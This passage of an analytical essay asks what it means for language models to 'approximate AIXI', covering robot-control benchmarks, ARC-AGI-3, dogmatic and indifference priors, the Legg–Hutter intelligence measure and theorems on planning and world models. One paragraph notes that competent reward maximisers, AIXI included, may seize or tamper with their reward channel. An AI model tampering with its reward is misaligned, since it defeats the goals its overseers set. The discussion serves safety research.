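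TasteVal is good evidence that models can choose informative experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private, so the models can't have memorised the answers. But prior knowledge may still reduce the number of experiments a model needs, as it does for a researcher who has read thousands of papers and knows what tends to fail. Machine learning is probably one of the subjects best represented in a model's training text.

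### Controlling a robot

Moving a body is much further from ordinary text. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

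*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports results for nine models that saw through a camera on a humanoid robot's head and acted by writing code, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 episodes and scored 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing packages. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms.

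Poor control software can make a capable model look like a poor learner. Laurente-Ticong also describes a separate experiment with real robot arms, in which Robocurve changed the control software but kept the same model, Astra. The model then stood three bottles upright in 10 out of 10 attempts, up from 5 out of 10.

Artificial Analysis also ran an experiment in which seven models broke a dish at least once, although the researchers had told them it was fragile. The models broke it because they couldn't control the robot's grip well enough, not because they had to explore to learn of the danger. Knowing about an irreversible mistake therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can avoid it.

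### Learning on the spot or prior knowledge

A model that wins an unfamiliar game in few moves may have learned quickly or may have started with a good idea of how such games work. People have the same advantage, since they already know about walls, keys and enemies. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report, describes a related problem it calls knowledge-dependent overfitting. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, so that even a new puzzle has a familiar format.

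ARC-AGI-3 results show some sign of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and that the model gained less on a private set of Witness puzzle games. This suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the format, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained the model on similar games.

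A better test would use rules that no training text could reveal. The British research agency ARIA has built a test along these lines, *An AI Scientist benchmark*, in which a model has to uncover invented rules by designing experiments with fictitious instruments. The researchers define how the instruments work, so knowledge of real physics doesn't tell the model which rules they chose.

One could go further and calculate how fast an ideal learner would be. Suppose a computer picks one of 1,024 rules at random, the model knows the full list, and each experiment has two possible results. An experiment then provides at most one bit, and identifying the rule takes ten bits. An agent that always picks an experiment which splits the remaining rules in half needs ten experiments. The number a model needs can be interpreted as follows:

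- If it regularly needs only four, information about the rule has leaked.
- If it needs about ten, it is choosing experiments almost perfectly.
- If it needs fifty, one can find out why by giving it the results of ten well-chosen experiments. If it then names the rule, its inference is sound and its choice of experiments is the weakness.

The same test can measure how strongly prior knowledge influences a model. Half the rules would agree with what the instruments' names suggest, and half would contradict it. A model that learns from results should need about the same number of experiments for both kinds, provided it knows that the computer picks at random.

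Even excellent results on ARC-AGI-3 are weak evidence that a model can learn any computable environment, as AIXI's prior allows AIXI to do. One hypothesis is that the model can learn any environment that a short program generates. Another is that it can learn only environments like those that people design for one another. If success on an ARC-AGI-3 game has probability 0.95 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second, a win shifts the odds toward the first by only about 6%. For a game with randomly generated rules that people would find bizarre, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, and a win would multiply the odds by nine.

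ARC Prize could not include games of that kind, because it excluded or revised any that people found too difficult. The games are also deterministic, with fixed goals. An agent can have low average error on such a collection and still make very large errors in environments that are rare in training, so a test of universality has to use environments that people do not find natural.

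## What "approximates AIXI" can mean

The claim that language models approximate AIXI leaves open which AIXI is meant and how to measure a model's distance from it. AIXI is a family of agents, one for each universal computer that could be used to define program length. Someone who chooses the computer after looking at the model can make the claim true of any model.

### An AIXI for every policy

Leike and Hutter showed this in their paper on bad universal priors. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as a language model that always writes its most probable token. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. Then build a new mixture in which $\nu$ dominates:

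$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number, and value is scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. The new mixture is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an agent that has followed $\pi$ so far gives $\nu$ a probability of about 99%. Experience can't lower this probability, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions until the agent departs from $\pi$. Departing is worth at most 0.0099, since it earns nothing if $\nu$ is true. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this mixture the dogmatic prior.

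If the agent has a finite lifetime, $\varepsilon$ can be small enough that AIXI never departs from $\pi$. Every policy, even always writing the same letter, is then exactly what AIXI would follow under some universal prior. The earlier result showed that any policy is optimal for some reward, whereas this one holds the reward fixed and varies only the prior.

The resulting agent can perform very badly. Suppose it earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third digit right. Under the dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI earns 1/3 per digit, less than it would by tossing a coin. It does better if it looks only one step ahead, because it then ignores the later punishment that the prior predicts for deviating from $\pi$.

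Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents that live $m$ steps. Its computer uses the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask to flip the agent's actions before the environment receives them. All masks are equally likely, so the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. Every policy is therefore optimal under this prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, the computable variant, from acting at all.

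Prediction is much less sensitive to the prior than action is. The dogmatic mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least $\varepsilon/2$ times the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, its total log loss can exceed the ordinary mixture's by at most $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits, however long the sequence. Yet the same change of prior can deprive an agent of nearly all its reward. We can therefore infer little about which version of AIXI, if any, a model acts like from evidence that it predicts almost as well as Solomonoff induction.

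### Actions, rewards, limits and tendencies

Once somebody has named a prior, "approximates AIXI" can still mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

The phrase could mean that the model chooses the same actions as AIXI after the same histories. Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers can compute the best action exactly for a small set of environments with stated weights. In the earlier choice between left and right, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent should try right only if more than six steps remain. Researchers could give a language model the two environments and their weights, then vary the number of steps remaining. A model that tries right with three steps left is exploring, but not by AIXI's calculation. One clear disagreement of this kind refutes the claim for that prior, while agreement confirms it only for the environments tested.

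A weaker claim is that the model earns nearly as much expected reward as AIXI:

$$V^*_\xi-V^\pi_\xi\le\varepsilon$$

Two agents can meet this criterion and still behave differently. Researchers can refute the claim that a model meets it without running AIXI, by finding another agent that earns more than $\varepsilon$ above the model on average over environments drawn from the same prior, because AIXI earns at least as much as that agent. Confirming the claim is harder because it requires an upper limit on what AIXI would earn.

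AIXI Labs believes that agents "converge towards some version of AIXI". This is a claim about a limit, so it has to specify what grows. In the Self-AIXI theorem, the number of steps in one environment grows, while the announcement is about agents growing more powerful. If the claim gives no rate of convergence, no finite record can refute it, because the agents might still converge later. A claim with a rate, such as the gap in reward halving with every tenfold increase in training computation, can fail a test. The claim also has to name a prior, because otherwise the dogmatic construction makes any agent match "some version" of AIXI.

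Another reason to doubt that power alone leads to AIXI is that AIXI can settle for a poor policy because its prior discourages exploration, and a better agent wouldn't copy that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that more exploration helps. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that explore more can therefore eventually get more reward than AIXI in their actual environment. Leike and Hutter describe one such agent, BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment. But it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because even the best policy gets little reward there.

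Finally, the claim could mean that models share AIXI's tendencies, such as exploring more when the horizon is longer or taking control of the reward channel. Safety researchers may care about this sense most, since a model can be dangerous in the way AIXI is without earning anything close to AIXI's reward. But many other agents share these tendencies. Any competent reward maximiser may tamper with its reward, for example. A more distinctive prediction is that each extra bit in the description of a hypothesis doubles the horizon needed to make testing it worthwhile. A model whose willingness to experiment didn't depend on the horizon or on the simplicity of the hypothesis would lack the tendency that comes from AIXI's prior.

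Even AIXI's tendencies depend on its prior. If $\pi$ is a policy that never touches the reward channel, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ leaves the channel alone as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from following $\pi$. The argument that AIXI would seize its reward therefore applies to AIXI with a reasonable prior, and "reasonable" has to be defined.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the second sense into a score. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It defines the intelligence of a policy $\pi$ as

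$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^\pi_\nu$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights are those of the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, because it maximises this very sum.

The three small programs from the earlier example show how the ranking can depend on the computer. A gives reward only for going left, B gives more reward for going right, and C never gives any. On another computer, A and B might swap lengths. The table gives the weighted average reward per step for two policies that never learn.

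| Computer | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| A takes 10 bits, B takes 12 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| A takes 12 bits, B takes 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

*Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that the ranking of agents can change in this way. It suggests limiting the complexity of the computer, and predicts that switching between simple computers would matter little for highly intelligent agents.

Leike and Hutter show that without such a limit, for any universal prior used for scoring, there is another that makes AIXI score almost as low as possible if AIXI uses it to choose actions. They also show that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

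Allowing only simple computers rules out some of these constructions. The computer behind a dogmatic prior has to contain a description of the policy it protects, and for a language model whose weights take a trillion bits, that description would be about a trillion bits long. But a computer that protects the policy of doing nothing would still be allowed, because that policy has a very short description. Simplicity is also measured relative to some computer, so we would still have to choose one. Leike and Hutter mention an attempt to avoid this choice by averaging over computers according to how easily they simulate one another, but it failed because no stable average exists.

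### Estimating the score

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. They generate programs at random, let the agent interact with each one for a fixed number of steps, and average the rewards:

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V^\pi_{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th program, and $\hat V^\pi_{p_i}$ is the reward from one trial with it. The formula needs no weights because random bits already produce short programs more often, in the right proportion.

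Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces a random symbol. On each turn, the program reads the agent's actions and prints a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. It must do this within 1,000 computation steps, and about 90% of programs do. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of its rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

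They acknowledged that the choice of programming language could matter a lot. A language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, and one built around logic would favour those good with logical rules. If someone could build a complex enough reference computer, it could simulate the real world, so that each challenge came up as often as it does in reality.

Such a test provides interactive environments that nobody designed for people, which ARC-AGI-3 lacks. If a language model scored well on thousands of random BF programs and learned the short ones faster than the long ones, that would be real evidence for the second sense of the claim. But a high score wouldn't show that the model can do long and complicated work. An environment whose shortest program has 100 bits can change the exact score by at most $2^{-100}$, and even a very large sample will almost certainly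 miss it. The measure therefore gives almost no weight to such environments, which include most of what people want from an agent.

A recent test replaces the bare computer with a language model. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, asks models to continue sequences and measures how hard each one is by

$$\min_p\big[-\log_2 P(p\mid\text{terms shown})+\log_2(\text{tokens used})\big]$$

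where $p$ is a description in ordinary language from which a small reference model can produce the right continuation, and $P$ is the probability that a reference model gives to the words of that description. Take the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The description "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is short for a language model, whereas a bare computer would need a program containing a good deal of geography.

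Across twelve language models, harder items had lower success rates (rank correlation −0.79), and the models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with Epoch AI's general capability index. The test therefore measures something that matters for current models. But it contains no actions or rewards, so it tests only the predictive half of AIXI. It also measures simplicity by the standards of human culture, so a model could do very well because it shares that culture, without any general preference for short programs.

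Hernández-Orallo mentions SuperARC, a test that removes cultural content and consists mostly of binary sequences. Language models asked for the pattern behind a sequence usually answered with the equivalent of "print this sequence". That counts against the universal reading, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because SuperARC doesn't check that each sequence has only one reasonable continuation.

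### Fixing the prior by what the learner knows

Ebtekar and colleagues would settle the choice of computer by giving it access to everything the learner already has. This restores much of the claim's meaning for prediction, because if researchers list a model's files, tools and training data before the test, nobody can later pick a computer that suits the results.

The theorem is less useful for action, because it bounds log loss on data that the learner can't influence and leaves out a constant that depends on the underlying computer. That constant can determine everything an agent does, and in the dogmatic example 7.6 bits were enough.

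Giving the computer access to the learner's information also brings back a problem that the limit on complexity had removed. That information may include the model's own parameters, and a short program can then specify the environment "punish every departure from what this model would do" by pointing to them. The program needs perhaps 100 bits instead of a trillion. An ordinary computer still gives this environment a negligible prior weight of $2^{-100}$. But a computer that gives it half the prior weight now has a short description too, so a rule that allows only simple computers no longer excludes that computer.

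*The Wrong Razor* (2026) argues that description length is the wrong foundation. For a finite list of hypotheses, any prior that gives each one some weight is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. For example, a hypothesis with probability 0.3 can have a two-bit codeword, which corresponds to a weight of 0.25. This makes Sterkenburg's objection about the choice of code precise. The paper proposes choosing the weakest correct description, the one that commits to least, and offers a different ideal agent on that basis. If that agent is the better ideal, closeness to AIXI is the wrong thing to measure.

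Fixing the prior in advance, as suggested earlier for prediction, also avoids most of these difficulties for action if researchers specify both the learner's information and the computer. The claim is then about one particular AIXI, so it can be false.

### From good predictions to good decisions

Suppose the prior is fixed and a model has learned to predict percepts almost as well as AIXI's mixture. Suwandi works out when an agent that plans with those predictions will get almost as much reward as AIXI.

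The setup has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, a learned model $\rho$ of how environments respond, and a behaviour policy $\beta$ that chose the actions in the training data. Every episode has at most $H$ steps and a total return between 0 and 1. The learned model is close to the mixture on the training data, in the sense that

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P^\beta_\xi\,\|\,P^\beta_\rho\big)\le\eta$$

where $P^\beta_\xi$ gives the probability of each complete history when $\beta$ acts and $\xi$ responds. As in Li and Teng's work on passive prediction, $\eta$ is the expected extra log loss over a whole episode, here counting only the percepts.

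A planner may go to places that $\beta$ seldom visited. The coverage coefficient measures how much more often it does so:

$$\kappa_\pi=\max_{h,a}\frac{\text{probability that }\pi\text{ reaches history }h\text{ and takes action }a}{\text{probability that }\beta\text{ does}}$$

If the training data come from engineers who ran the test in one session out of 100, and the planner always runs it, $\kappa_\pi$ is at least 100. If the planner does something that never occurred in the data, $\kappa_\pi$ is infinite.

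Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $\xi$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that looks best under $\rho$. If both have coverage coefficients of at most $\kappa$, the reward lost by planning with $\rho$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*}_\xi-V^{\hat\pi}_\xi\le\sqrt{2\ln2\;\kappa\,\eta}$$

With $\kappa=100$ and $\eta=0.0001$ bits, the loss is at most 0.12. The bound is informative only if $\kappa\eta$ is below about 0.72, because the loss can't exceed 1. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token text, $\eta$ is 10 bits, so the bound is uninformative even with perfect coverage.

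The requirement is easier to meet when one available plan is clearly better than the others. In the bug example, testing first is worth 1 and the best immediate repair is worth 0.6. If the agent chooses among a few such plans and $\kappa$ is 100 for all of them, an $\eta$ below about 0.0012 bits guarantees that it tests first.

Suwandi gives an example in which $\eta$ is zero and the planner still fails. An agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action gives reward 1 with probability 1/2, which the learned model predicts correctly. The other action gives reward 1 with probability 9/10, but the model predicts 1/10. The behaviour policy always chose the safe action, so the model's predictions on the data are as good as the mixture's. The planner chooses the safe action and loses 9/10 − 1/2 = 2/5 in expected reward. The bound doesn't apply because the data don't cover the better action.

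In another example, every action does occur in the data. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at each of $L$ steps and receives a reward only at the end. The reward is 1 with probability 1/2 for every string of actions except all zeros, for which the probability is 1/4. The model predicts the correct probability for every string except all zeros, for which it predicts 3/4. If $\beta$ chooses at random and $L$ is 20, the all-zeros string occurs about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the loss. But a planner that picks the string with the highest predicted reward will pick all zeros, and its expected reward will be 1/4 instead of 1/2.

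Tree search over a model's predictions has the same weakness. An agent that sampled its plan from past behaviour would almost never choose the string of zeros. Better planning can therefore make an agent with an imperfect model do worse.

Coverage doesn't have to be perfect everywhere. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a policy enters a branch which it reaches more than $c$ times as often as $\beta$ did. The learned model then misjudges the policy's value by at most

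$$\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

With $\delta=0.02$, $c=10$ and $\eta=0.001$, the error is at most about 0.08. An agent that rarely leaves familiar situations can rely on its model, even if the model's predictions are useless in unfamiliar ones.

Suwandi also proves a lower bound on prediction error for a universal mixture. For infinitely many computable environments $\mu$, some learned model meets the training condition and still has an extra prediction error in $\mu$ of order

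$$\kappa_\pi\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

In this construction, the model is wrong only after the agent first sees an opening sequence of percepts that is rare under the mixture and identifies the environment, and then takes an action that $\beta$ seldom took there. In the earlier passive example, an environment with weight $2^{-20}$ and an $\eta$ of 0.01 allowed an extra error of about 10,000. If the action is also 100 times rarer in the data than in use, the extra error grows to about a million. Requiring the model to be computable doesn't remove this penalty. The two factors multiply only if the agent has already seen enough to identify the environment. Before that, only the coverage factor applies.

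An agent can get almost the same expected reward as AIXI and still disagree with it on every action. Suppose two environments are equally likely. Action 0 gives a reward of 1 in the first, action 1 gives a reward of 1 in the second, and the other action gives 0 in each case. Both actions have an expected reward of 1/2, so an ideal planner that breaks ties in favour of action 0 takes action 0. A planner whose learned model slightly overrates action 1 takes action 1. The two planners have the same expected reward, but in each environment one gets 1 and the other gets 0.

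The theorems apply to any model that satisfies their assumptions, but Suwandi doesn't show that any trained network does. A low loss on ordinary text doesn't establish a small $\eta$, because the assumption concerns responses to actions in the specified mixture of environments. The assumption also fails if the demonstrators knew something that the transcripts omit. A short memory can break it too. If the agent discards one random bit that it will later need to predict, $\eta$ can't fall below one bit, however long training lasts. The results on reward require an agent that comes close to maximising reward under its own predictions, and a language model that samples its next command may not do so. They also compare the agent with the best policy under the mixture, not with one that knows the true environment. They cover only finite episodes and probabilities that add up to one, so extending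 them to AIXI's original mixture remains open.

### From competence to structure

The inference in the July comment runs in the opposite direction, from the competence of language models to a resemblance with AIXI. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) supports part of that inference by proving that an agent that can reach many multi-step goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works.

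They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state, that the rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach this state, then that one", and always chooses the same action after the same history and goal. For every goal with up to $n$ stages, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $p$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anybody who can query the agent can then calculate an estimate $\hat p$ with

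$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 stages and 0.024 for goals with 1,001.

The proof extracts the estimate from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a command works with an unknown probability. The agent succeeds if it correctly bets whether the command will work more than $k$ times in the next 100 attempts. It bets no by starting with action $a$ and yes by starting with action $b$. A competent agent starts with $b$ when $k$ is small and with $a$ when $k$ is large. If it switches at about $k = 70$, the command works about 70% of the time.

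This avoids the emptiness of the dogmatic prior, because although one can attribute beliefs and a goal to an agent that acts at random, its choices between bets wouldn't reveal the true probabilities. The requirement of several stages is also essential. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

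In tests on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Language models usually sample their actions, and they can't see the whole state of a computer. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases, provided $\delta$ is below 1/2. For agents that can't see the whole state, the goals in the proof refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, as when a user asks it to make the tests pass, even an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes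 leaves open what such an agent must know.

A world model in this sense is much less than AIXI has. It describes one environment, and the agent may have learned it over millions of training runs or received it from a programmer. AIXI starts without such a model and weighs every computable environment as percepts arrive. The goals come from outside, so the theorem also applies to an agent that follows each instruction and does not seek reward. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. Their assumptions also exclude traps, which are a large part of the reason to study AIXI. The agent also doesn't have to learn about very rare events.

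An agent that adapts to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, according to an earlier result cited by Richens and colleagues. They show that adapting in this way takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. For example, an agent might know that two quantities move together, and reach every goal that involves them, without knowing which one causes the other. If somebody intervened on one of them, the agent would need to know. A causal model of this kind still falls short of a universal prior, because the changes all affect one familiar system.

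Researchers could adapt the bets to look for such a prior directly. Before a model has seen any percepts from an unfamiliar environment, they would offer it a choice between a reward if one rule holds and a reward if another does. They would then vary the sizes of the two rewards and use the point at which the model switches its choice to calculate the relative weights it acts on. If those weights roughly halved with each additional bit needed to write the rule in a programming language chosen in advance, both for rules that people find natural and for rules that they don't, the model would share AIXI's prior in a sense that most competent agents do not.
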